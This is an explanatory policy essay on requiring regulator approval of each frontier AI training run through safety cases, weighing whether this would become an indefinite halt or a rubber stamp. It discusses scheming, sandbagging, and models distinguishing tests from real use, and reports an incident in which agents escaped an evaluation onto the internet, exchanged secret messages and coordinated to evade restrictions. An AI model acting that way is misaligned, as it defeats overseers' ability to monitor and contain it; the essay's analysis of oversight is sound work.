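# Run-by-run approval of frontier AI training: indefinite halt or rubber stamp?

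## What approving training runs one at a time would involve

Under run-by-run approval, a proposed rule for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, a developer could not start or continue a covered training run until a regulator had accepted a safety case for that run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity carries acceptably low risk in a specified setting. The rule could be used to end a halt on frontier training (training models at least as capable as the best existing ones), because work could restart one run at a time without anyone having to certify AI development as a whole. Some critics think no argument available today could pass, so approval would never come. Others think regulators under commercial and geopolitical pressure would accept weak arguments.

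Training gives a model its abilities, and for large language models it has two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over large amounts of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. At this stage the model no longer only predicts text but also acts, often with software tools, and it learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be what its developers intended. A run can therefore be hazardous well before anyone outside the company uses the model.

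### What a safety case contains

Safety cases come from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, link their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which people began to doubt that following fixed design rules made a plant safe. A safety case requires a company to argue that its plant is safe, not just show that it followed the rules. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

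Buhl and colleagues divide a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The developer states a setting, makes a claim about risk in that setting, argues for the claim, and supports each step of the argument with evidence. The claim has to meet a number, or at least a standard. Here that is the risk limit, the highest probability of catastrophe that a permitted run may carry. In their sketch, they call a risk unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people is 1 in 10 million or more. They expect early cases to use less strict substitutes, mainly capability thresholds, which are measured levels of model ability beyond which extra conditions apply.

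To argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe, a developer can say that the model is too weak to cause one, that safeguards would stop it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other trusted AI systems have assessed it as safe. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought only the first argument had reasonably established methods behind it, and they expected that argument to stop working once models became capable enough.

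A short example, with every figure invented, shows how the parts fit. Suppose a developer wants to put an already approved model through four months of reinforcement learning on software tasks. The regulator's risk limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the run leads to a catastrophe. The setting is one data centre with no route to the internet, a fixed computing budget, a short list of people who may use the model, and an automatic stop if it passes a set score on a hacking test. The developer argues that a catastrophe would need three things to happen:

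- the run produces a model able to cause one (estimated at 1 in 10);
- that model tries to get past its restrictions (1 in 50, given that it is able);
- nobody stops it, because both the monitoring and the containment fail, containment being the technical barriers that limit what a model can reach (1 in 1,000, given that it tries).

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 500,000, a fifth of the limit. As evidence, the developer offers test scores from earlier runs, records of how earlier models behaved, and the results of a month-long test in which hired attackers tried to break out of the same data centre.

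A competent reviewer would challenge the third number first, because the attackers were people, and a model that is both able and trying might do better. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the total becomes 1 in 50,000, twice the limit, and the case fails. The reviewer might also notice that the argument leaves out the possibility that someone could steal the weights and cause the catastrophe elsewhere. The arithmetic is trivial and the estimates are shaky, but with the argument laid out this way, two people who disagree about the run can see exactly which estimate they disagree about.

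### Where the idea came from

An early version appeared in a 2023 proposal on an online forum. It set two limits on compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Government inspectors would have to oversee any run above the lower limit as it happened. Runs above the higher limit would be prohibited unless a supermajority of an expert board found the developer's safety argument convincing and every government party to the rules agreed. Both limits would rise slightly each day, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in ability, and the board could quickly vote to lower them if a discovery made training more efficient. The unanimity condition is severe because any one government could block any run above the higher limit for reasons unrelated to safety.

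Buhl and colleagues, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI a year later, describe the safety case in more detail than the institution that would review it. Their main example is deployment, though they say a safety case could also inform the decision to start a training run. They point out that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a facility. They think the same approach suits frontier AI because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, the companies have the expertise, and only a handful of well-funded developers would be covered. They also warn that because review relies on judgement, inadequate cases might sometimes pass and reviewers could grant undue favours.

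Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated September 2024, online July 2025), explicitly goes further, to permission for individual runs. Governments were beginning to ask for prior notice of frontier runs. Belfield argues that this could grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and in time into pre-approval of the kind regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. On this view, a run should not happen if regulators cannot satisfy themselves that the risk is low enough. Governments could press developers to comply by making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on it.

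Belfield expects the extra burden to be small because companies already plan these runs carefully and assess their risks. That seems right if companies only have to share their assessments, but it is much less clear if they have to meet a limit that someone else has set.

### From notice to renewal

Together, the proposals give a procedure of about seven steps. First, the developer notifies the regulator that it plans a run above some compute threshold. Belfield explains that compute is the trigger because a company knows beforehand how much a run will use but often learns what the model can do only after training it. In 2024 the usual threshold was 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure compute. The threshold is crude because the runs that matter most are above-frontier runs, those a developer expects to produce a model more capable than any already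 approved, and better algorithms could bring such a run in under it. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic gains would weaken the whole scheme. A developer could also split one run into several smaller ones, which the 2023 proposal tried to prevent by counting all the compute in a model's ancestry, including the compute behind any models that wrote its training data.

The developer then makes a formal submission, which Belfield lists as covering expected capabilities and risks, information security, and the plan for testing. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear licensing the regulator usually comments on early drafts, so the formal submission rarely surprises either side.

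Reviewers then ask whether the conclusion would follow if all the supporting claims were true, and whether the evidence supports those claims. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers rerun some of the developer's tests themselves. Belfield would allow outside auditors to do the assessment. The 2023 proposal required government inspectors who had never had a conflict of interest with the company, but acknowledged that experience of frontier AI would help. Inspectors who meet both criteria would be hard to find because the field has so few employers.

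The regulator can approve a run, reject it, or approve it with conditions, and the rule must also specify what happens if the regulator does not finish in time. The American AI Security Act, a bill on model release that Congress has not passed, would give the National Security Agency 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer may deploy if the government misses the deadline. Under the 2023 proposal, the run would remain forbidden if the regulator made no decision. Whatever the quality of its reviews, an understaffed regulator would therefore approve models by default under the bill and bring training to a standstill under the 2023 proposal.

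Conditions make the setting described in the safety case binding on the developer. In the invented example, they would include the lack of an internet connection, the computing budget and the automatic stop. The regulator uses monitoring to check whether the developer is meeting the conditions and whether the assumptions still hold. The 2023 proposal reserved a fixed share of each run's compute for tests during training and let inspectors pause a run on evidence of danger, though the developer could appeal. Belfield adds usage reports from the largest data centres to prevent undeclared runs elsewhere. One technique he cites sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work.

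The last step is renewal. The case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompting around the model, and for additional training up to about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Once either allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case. A training approval could similarly expire when the run reaches a compute budget, a date or a capability threshold, whichever comes first.

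### Permission to train and permission to release

Reviewers can test a model when a developer asks to release it, but when a developer asks to train one, they have only forecasts, results from earlier models, and facts about the place where the training will happen. Evidence about the new model arrives during the run, so a sensible rule covers the decision to continue as well as the decision to start. The case for training is easier to make in one respect, because the developer controls the building, the network and the list of users, and so can rely on containment in a way that it cannot once millions of people have access. Accepting that case therefore justifies very little beyond the training. Belfield separates the two decisions, with a "release gate" at which regulators would authorise deployment on the basis of independent tests.

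Most existing work concerns the release of models. Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers by background, object that AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model looks safe to deploy, whereas a safety case in aviation or defence grows with the system from design to decommissioning. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, with tests as an additional check. They also object to separate documents such as a "pretraining safety case", because choices at one stage affect the hazards at the next. This is a difficulty for run-by-run approval, which splits the work by design. The natural fix is to keep one growing document per model family and require the regulator to accept the current version at each run. Nuclear licensing is also done in stages, with a construction permit first and an operating licence later.

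An incident in July 2026 shows why requiring approval only at release is too late for some risks. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a release approval requirement would not have applied. A training approval might not have caught it either, unless its conditions covered the tests that developers run on a model between training and release.

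### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, no federal law in force requires permission before a training run or a release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly says this framework must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September is also voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main content as internal and external auditors who assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a licensing system for releases would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That fits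 poorly with the order as MeriTalk reports it, and the claim concerns releases, not training runs.

The states have gone further, but by a different route. California's SB 53 stops well short of requiring a permit. It lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says this approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. For Europe, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, gives one indication of where the obligations mainly fall. It applies OpenAI's risk process to models deployed externally and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, in some cases to models used internally. This is the company's reading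 of its duties and cannot settle what European law requires.

Voluntary statements now address training runs more directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Several bills would create binding powers, but Congress has passed none of them.

| Proposal | What the government could do | When it could act | Described by |
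|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Review models and make recommendations that developers must generally carry out | Before release | MeriTalk |
| MONITOR Act | License models | Before release | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Test models, block release, set bounds on capability growth or on inputs to development | Before internal or external deployment; the bounds could reach training | Hashim and colleagues |
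| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | After an incident | Broadband Breakfast |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a new federal body has rules and review processes | Before development | Its sponsors |

The last of these comes nearest to run-by-run approval. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, pairs the pause with a ban on superintelligence, so developers could not apply to train the most capable systems. For less capable systems, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as in effect a permit system in which a new department would issue credentials to laboratories. Credentialing a laboratory is a weaker check than approving each run, because a credentialed laboratory could start training something much more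 dangerous than anything it had shown the regulator.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that an American version of the full rule would need a new statute, because courts require Congress itself to authorise agency powers over major questions. They think an approval rule covering training, the release of weights and paid access would probably survive a free-speech challenge. They worry more that agencies make rules slowly while AI advances quickly.

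### A halt and a rubber stamp

Whether run-by-run approval amounts to an indefinite halt or a rubber stamp depends on the regulator's decisions, not its intentions. An indefinite halt approves no runs in practice, however safe they are. A rubber stamp approves runs above the risk limit about as readily as runs below it. In both cases, the decision no longer depends on how risky the run is. A halt refuses runs below the limit (false refusals), and a rubber stamp permits runs above it (false approvals).

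The share of applications approved doesn't show whether run-by-run approval has become an indefinite halt or a rubber stamp, because it also depends on how many of the proposed runs are safe. A fairly good regulator might approve 90% of safe runs and 10% of dangerous ones. If 90 of the next 100 applications are safe, it approves 82 of them (81 safe and 1 dangerous). If only 10 are safe, it approves 18 (9 safe and 9 dangerous), though its skill hasn't changed. A second regulator that ignores the files and approves 18 of every 100 applications by lottery would have the same approval rate in the second case, even though it is a rubber stamp by the definition above.

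Very low and very high approval rates are no easier to interpret. A regulator that refuses every application may be doing its job well, if every proposed run really is above the limit. Buhl and colleagues would accept that result for release, since they think sufficiently advanced systems should wait until someone can write an adequate case for them. Refusing every application becomes an indefinite halt only if a safe run would also be refused, and there may be no safe run on file to check against. A regulator that approves nearly everything may also be strict, because developers who have discussed drafts with it for months will not formally submit a case they expect to lose. Developers who expect refusal whatever they write may stop applying, and the regulator would then have no refusals on record despite the halt.

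Outcomes also don't quickly show whether a decision was right. A run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is a hundred times over the limit in the invented example, but it would still end without incident 999 times in 1,000. A refused run has no outcome, so nobody learns whether it would have been safe.

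## The case that approval would never come

Run-by-run approval could become an indefinite halt because the regulator is slow, understaffed or hostile. Critics also make the more serious charge that even a quick, competent and fair regulator would refuse every above-frontier run, because nobody yet knows how to write an adequate safety case for one. The argument has five steps.

1. The developer must show that the run's risk is below the limit. If the evidence leaves this open, the regulator refuses.
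2. When the developer applies, the model does not exist, so nobody can test it.
3. The evidence on hand comes from weaker models, and it may not carry over to a stronger one.
4. Current methods cannot rule out scheming, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend while hiding that it does so. A capable model that schemed could cause a catastrophe.
5. So no honest safety case passes, and the regulator approves nothing.

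Because the burden of proof lies with the developer, unresolved doubt about whether evidence from earlier models applies to the next one is enough to stop a run. Such doubt is reasonable because, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and nobody understands well how performance grows with compute. A clean record is also weak evidence, since a weak model might behave well only because it could not get away with anything else. If, to use invented figures, safe models always had well-behaved predecessors and scheming models had them 90% of the time, a clean record would be only about 1.1 times as likely for a safe model as for a scheming one (a likelihood ratio of 1.1). A reviewer who thought scheming 20% likely before reading the record should still think it about 18% likely afterwards.

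Testing the new model while it trains would help, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can learn to tell a test from real use. Such a model could deliberately underperform (sandbagging) or hide its goals until the tests were over.

The five steps have a gap because they assume that a scheming model could do serious harm from inside its training environment, which a developer relying on containment would deny.

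Hastings-Woodhouse accepts something close to the conclusion anyway. She describes a hypothetical American government project to build AI that matches people in every cognitive area. Technical teams would present a safety case at several checkpoints, the first before pretraining, and a board would have to approve each case by a supermajority. She wants the project to keep strictly to this standard, but she thinks watertight cases for very advanced models may not be possible by the time those models can be trained. Pauses are therefore "likely to be necessary". Her project would have no American competitors, which would make a pause easier, and she thinks it is unclear how long the research needed for watertight cases would take.

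### Evidence that only a forbidden run could supply

Critics add that the rule is circular. Training a model and studying it would give the best evidence on whether models at that level of ability scheme, but the rule forbids training one until the evidence is in. If the regulator would accept only evidence from the run itself, waiting would not help.

The less researchers can learn without the forbidden run, the tighter the circle is. They can still study existing models, and they can deliberately train small models to misbehave and check whether their detection methods notice. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, doubts that this would settle much, because it is hard to build a test model that resembles a real schemer closely enough. His doubt seems fair to me for now, but researchers can improve this substitute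 evidence without training anything larger.

The circularity would exist even without an approval rule. An unregulated developer also lacks evidence that a model is safe before training it, and trains it to find out. That is a sensible way to learn about most products, but Hastings-Woodhouse worries that it may not work for AI more powerful than its makers, because losing control of such a system would be irreversible. For those runs, the rule only stops developers from taking that risk.

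The objection is stronger against a rule that also covers more modest runs. Suppose a somewhat more capable model would be fairly safe to train, and researchers could learn a lot from it about how scheming develops. The safety case for that run has to include the risk but not the value of what researchers would learn. A regulator that considers only the risk of each run will refuse some experiments that would have made later runs safer.

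### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt suggested in January 2025 that what he calls a high-assurance safety case might require an AI company to show a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's whole life. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) He thought companies had less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, one of them built and used an AI that beat top human experts at practically every task a person can do remotely.

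One obstacle is that the developer would have to protect the model's weights from theft, even by the world's most capable states in their highest-priority operations. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to reach that level of security in four years, especially without crippling its own productivity.

The other obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt considered a case in which the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on similar models all pointed away from scheming, and gave this about a 15% chance. Even then, he expected to be left with a 3% probability that the model was scheming. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio that he puts at 13 to 1 (the exact figure is a little over 12).

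If 10,000 models all reached this best case, about 300 would be schemers and 9,700 would not. A further test that passes every safe model can pass no more than about 24 of the schemers if schemers are to make up at most 0.25% of the models that pass. So the test has to catch about 92% of the models that are trying to beat it, with no false alarms. From a less favourable starting point, such as a 20% chance of scheming, the required ratio is about 100 to 1.

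The further evidence could also come from control, which means safeguards that prevent a catastrophe even if the model is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction in risk by this route could not be achieved without an unacceptable burden, and a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction could not. A tenfold reduction from 3% leaves about 0.3%, slightly over his limit. If the two judgements are independent, the chance of getting both the favourable evidence and the tenfold reduction is 15% times 60%, or 9%, and theft would still have to be dealt with. His figure of under 20% also has to cover less likely routes, such as a breakthrough in reading a model's internal workings.

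He considered whether earlier AI systems could do much of the research. On optimistic assumptions, a year with AI that triples the pace of work and a year with AI that multiplies it by ten would add about six years of progress, after delays and other friction halve the benefit. But five of those six years come from the tenfold systems, which would need their own safety case, at least to show that they were not sabotaging the research, so the circularity problem arises again one step earlier.

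These estimates depend heavily on prior beliefs, as Greenblatt acknowledges for scheming. He wrote for readers who already accepted that such an AI could be an existential danger and might scheme, and he measured risk roughly as well-regarded safety researchers would. He thought colleagues two to four times more optimistic than he was would still not expect to rule scheming out. But someone who started by giving scheming a 1 in 1,000 chance would already be under the limit on that count and would hardly need the extra evidence. The estimates also depend on the limit itself. At 1%, a figure he had some sympathy for, the ratio needed in the best case drops to about 3 to 1.

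Greenblatt also points out that a developer may be 80% sure its models are safe without being able to prove safety in 80% of cases. If four out of five proposed models would turn out harmless but nobody can tell which four, a strict regulator refuses the four harmless models along with the fifth.

Greenblatt was estimating what companies would do while competing with each other, and he set aside a pause imposed on all of them. He thought a company that waited for a high-assurance case would wait many years and lose its place at the frontier, and he did not want the more responsible companies to do that alone. A binding approval rule would remove the four-year deadline his estimate depends on. His numbers are therefore good evidence that a case is unlikely to be ready by early 2029, but only indirect evidence about what a longer halt could achieve.

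### What has changed since January 2025

Nearly half of the four years have passed, and the politics has changed more than Greenblatt expected. He wrote that few AI companies had publicly accepted that slowing down might ever be good, and he thought strong government action was unlikely in the near term. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that they were willing to slow down.

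On 30 November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, went further. According to Common Dreams, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models, government power to block models that fail independent safety tests, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice for a company to make voluntarily, but Greenblatt was talking about a wait of many years.

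The evidence about model behaviour has become less reassuring, and Greenblatt's best case needed all of it to look favourable. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet in the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to get round their restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The account comes from politicians arguing for a ban, and whether the agents were scheming depends on what they were trying to achieve. But a reviewer who had read about the episode would find it harder to get down to 3%.

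### What safety-case researchers expect

A later survey, posted on an online forum, asked researchers who work on AI safety cases whether convincing cases would exist before AI could cause a catastrophe. According to its summary, cases covering existential risk from more advanced systems are probably at least five years away. The survey is thin evidence of a consensus. The author emailed an unstated number of researchers and quotes two who replied, one of them anonymously. The other answers come from published work, including Greenblatt's.

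Joshua Clymer, the only one of the two respondents to give dates, thought the answer depended on the catastrophe. For misuse of today's models to make chemical or biological weapons, he thought companies could already provide high assurance, since skilled testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards and the company could watch black markets for ways around them. For extinction-level threats from dramatically superhuman AI, he did not expect high assurance for at least five years, because there is little scientific agreement on how to justify safety and little room for trial and error. The anonymous respondent listed three obstacles: AI has too many uses, it improves too quickly, and it is hard to say how confident anyone should be in a claim that it is safe.

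Clymer was more hopeful about a lower standard. He thought that with a couple of years of careful research, developers could be more than 90%, and perhaps more than 95%, confident that a superintelligent system was safe. People would first test an AI system and come to trust it with a limited set of tasks, including building and checking a slightly more capable system. They would then trust that new system with harder tasks, including building the next one, and so on.

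A residual risk of 5% to 10% is 20 to 40 times Greenblatt's limit, so Clymer's optimism is closer to Greenblatt's pessimism than it looks. A scheming system anywhere in the chain could also vouch for a successor that schemes too. Clymer's five-year figure is for systems far beyond human ability. A regulator deciding on the next run faces a much smaller jump, and neither reply includes an estimate of how long a case for that would take.

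### Who accepts a halt, and who objects to one

Some people would agree with all five steps and regard the result as the rule working properly. They think that if nobody can show a run is safe, the right answer is "not yet".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, takes this position in its treaty proposals. It wants a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the computation used in training, and to stop research that leads towards superintelligence, until development can continue without the risk of catastrophe. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, an open letter with a large and varied list of signatories, called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Both proposals would allow the halt to end but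 set no date, and broad scientific consensus would be hard to reach in a field whose experts disagree this much.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act works differently, and its two parts have different conditions for ending. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, so no evidence of safety would lift it. Announcing the bill, Sanders said he wanted to "ban the creation of systems that humanity cannot fully control". Full control is a stricter standard than a risk limit, because a safety case can only argue that the chance of losing control is small.

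The pause on other advanced AI would be much easier to end. Scripps News reports that it would last until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules. These conditions are administrative, so a president could prolong the pause by leaving the department half empty, or shorten it by staffing it quickly and writing lenient rules, whatever the science showed. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that after the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before public deployment.

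How much developers can still do after the pause depends on the definitions. The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most tasks, or to be able to plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A developer could argue that the newer wording excludes a system that only equals human performance. Roll Call also describes a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. On a broad reading, that could cover many language models already in use, since a model that can write convincing fiction can probably also deceive people. The department could then refuse nearly every frontier application without weighing any safety case.

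The bill has little chance of passing soon in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which also reports support from current employees of AI companies. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a looser commitment than the permanent ban he was endorsing.

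Opponents of a halt can use the same five steps to reject the rule. If nobody can earn a permit, the permit system is a disguised ban, and a legislature that adopts it has banned frontier training without voting to do so. The charge of disguise applies to anyone who offers run-by-run approval as a way out of a halt while privately expecting every application to fail, but not to Sanders, who says publicly that he wants to "hit the brakes".

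Run-by-run approval can differ very little from a moratorium. In one online debate about a global moratorium, a participant who preferred targeted regulation argued that a pause asks developers to prove that AI in the abstract can be safe, whereas an approval body asks them to prove that a particular model is. The other side answered that under a moratorium lasting until it is safe to proceed, a developer could always offer proof about its own model, so the disagreement was mostly about words. If that is right, opponents of approval can fairly describe it as a moratorium from which developers may apply for exemptions.

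Clymer, who is sympathetic to safety cases, makes a milder version of the complaint. He said in the survey that safety cases have historically been burdensome, running to hundreds of pages and being reviewed very slowly in industries such as nuclear power. He thought they would restrict AI development much more than reports of the risks companies observe, and he preferred the reports for the near term.

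Amodei's position shows how much depends on the standard of proof. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Yet he also wants companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further. If those thresholds were as strict as Greenblatt's limit, and Greenblatt's estimates were right, the scheme would produce the pause that Amodei rejects. To support thresholds while opposing a pause, he has to accept a looser limit or think that the evidence is, or soon will be, much better than Greenblatt thought. He does say he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

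### From "not today" to "never"

Run-by-run approval would halt training indefinitely only if no safety case passes today, research done during the halt will not produce one that does, and no worthwhile run is small enough for the existing evidence to cover.

The length of a halt depends on how fast research strengthens the evidence. Suppose the developer needs a likelihood ratio of about 12 to 1, as in Greenblatt's best case, and current methods can support 3 to 1 (an invented figure). If research strengthens the evidence by half each year, the developer reaches 12 to 1 in about three and a half years. If it strengthens the evidence by a tenth each year, the wait is nearly 15 years. The halt lasts for ever only if research achieves nothing or stalls before reaching 12 to 1. A disagreement about the pace of research can therefore look like a disagreement about whether approval is possible.

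There are reasons to expect progress. A company that cannot train its next model until it has a convincing case has a strong motive to move its best people onto the problem. The work would also have no deadline, and Greenblatt's estimate is so low because of the deadline. He thought that reverse-engineering a model into something people could understand was possible but very unlikely within four years. But a halt would also take away some of the help he counted on. Five of his six extra years come from AI systems that make research ten times faster, and a strict regulator might never allow anyone to train those systems. Researchers would then have to work through those years themselves. They would also be studying models that may lack the abilities that make scheming dangerous, so some questions might stay open however long they worked.

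The size of the step matters at least as much. Evidence from an old model is poor support for a new one a hundred times larger, but very good support for one trained in almost the same way with 1% more compute. A regulator who refused that second run would need some reason to think the approved model was unsafe too. So a case for a small enough step could pass, unless the models already approved should not have been.

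Company safety policies indicate how large a moderate step might be. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Growing effective compute a hundredfold would take seven runs if each one doubled it, and three if each multiplied it by six. If every approval took six months, seven approvals would take three and a half years. Companies would complain about the delay, with some justification, but it would not be an indefinite halt.

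Small steps don't remove the difficulty. An ability can appear suddenly between one run and the next. If an approved model is already scheming undetected, its good record will count in favour of its successor. The risks also add up. Seven runs at 0.25% each carry a combined risk of about 1.7%, so a developer with a lifetime limit of 0.25% would have to keep each run to roughly a seventh of that. Small steps would give each application better evidence but a stricter limit. They make approval easier only if the evidence improves faster than the limit tightens, and nobody has measured whether it does.

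The five steps make a strong case against approving a large jump in ability soon under a limit like Greenblatt's, but a much weaker case that a regulator could never approve a series of modest runs after some years of research. They also depend on the regulator refusing whenever evidence is missing. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whose essay Common Dreams describes, also doubt that anyone can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, but they expect companies to carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

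## The case that weak safety cases would be approved

A regulator that approves a training run unless someone can show that it is dangerous becomes a rubber stamp, because of the same ignorance that leads a strict regulator to refuse every above-frontier run.

Westover and Sheffield expect run-by-run approval to become a rubber stamp. Their essay of 30 November 2026 responded to the legislative proposals that Amodei published the same day. According to Common Dreams, they think case-by-case regulation is doomed because they doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers. They warn that Amodei's plan could create "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture" instead of halting dangerous development. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting a set of rules to serve private welfare ahead of public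 welfare.

Predicting a rubber stamp requires both the claim about scientific ignorance and a political assumption that a regulator in doubt will usually approve the run. Someone who accepts the claim about ignorance but expects regulators to refuse when in doubt should predict a halt.

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also recommends an alternative in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Approving dangerous runs looks terrible compared with a ten-year delay, but it is harder to say whether it is also worse than having no regulator.

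### When a bad approval is worse than none

A rubber stamp would make training runs more dangerous if people relaxed because of it, and would otherwise only waste time. Without a regulator, an engineer who doubts a run may object, a board may postpone it, and legislators may push for a halt. Official approval gives all of them a reason to stop worrying, and it gives the company a defence if something goes wrong.

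Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies would propose ten dangerous runs over the next few years. With no regulator, internal objections and public pressure stop four, and six go ahead. With a weak regulator, two of the ten are refused, but everyone else relaxes and stops only one of the remaining eight, so seven go ahead. That is one more than with no regulator, even though the regulator itself stopped two. If the others had still stopped two, six would have gone ahead, the same number as with no regulator.

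So the claim depends on how much caution an approval displaces, which nobody has measured for AI. Developers lobby over the rules and loosen their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. That leaves less voluntary caution to displace. But approval could still displace political caution, because a legislature that has just created an approval agency is unlikely to vote for a halt the following year, even if the agency turns out to be feeble. Weak approval could therefore do a great deal of harm if a halt was a real possibility, but if it wasn't, a weak regulator that occasionally refuses something may be a small improvement.

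### How pressure reaches the regulator

Even honest regulators can approve weak safety cases, in large part because the laboratories have more of the expertise needed to judge them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

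In the invented safety case for four months of reinforcement learning, the reviewer challenged the containment estimate because the hired attackers were human. A better estimate would require an AI system about as capable as the one the run might create, a copy of the data centre, and people who can stage such an attack. If only the developer has these, she has to ask the developer to check its own answer, much as American aviation officials relied on Boeing when certifying the 737 MAX. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, thinks that building the capacity to govern the most advanced systems will take years and that governments need to start before those systems exist.

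Industry could pay for the expertise. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded group that polices Wall Street and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026), laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily before release, and the review would later become a condition of entering the market. Industry funding would probably attract better reviewers, but their salaries would depend on the companies they review, and if they wanted a new job, they would mostly have to apply to those same companies.

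Refusing a run also has an immediate, visible cost, while the danger it averts is uncertain and may be years away. In an invented example, refusing a run costs the developer and its customers $5 billion, and the run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with $20 trillion in lost lives and damage. Approving it carries an expected loss of $20 billion, so the regulator should refuse. But the official hears about the full $5 billion this month, from the company, its investors and a minister. The catastrophe may come after he has left, with its cause in dispute. If he therefore gives the expected loss a tenth of its proper weight, he counts it as $2 billion and approves the run, even without believing it is safe.

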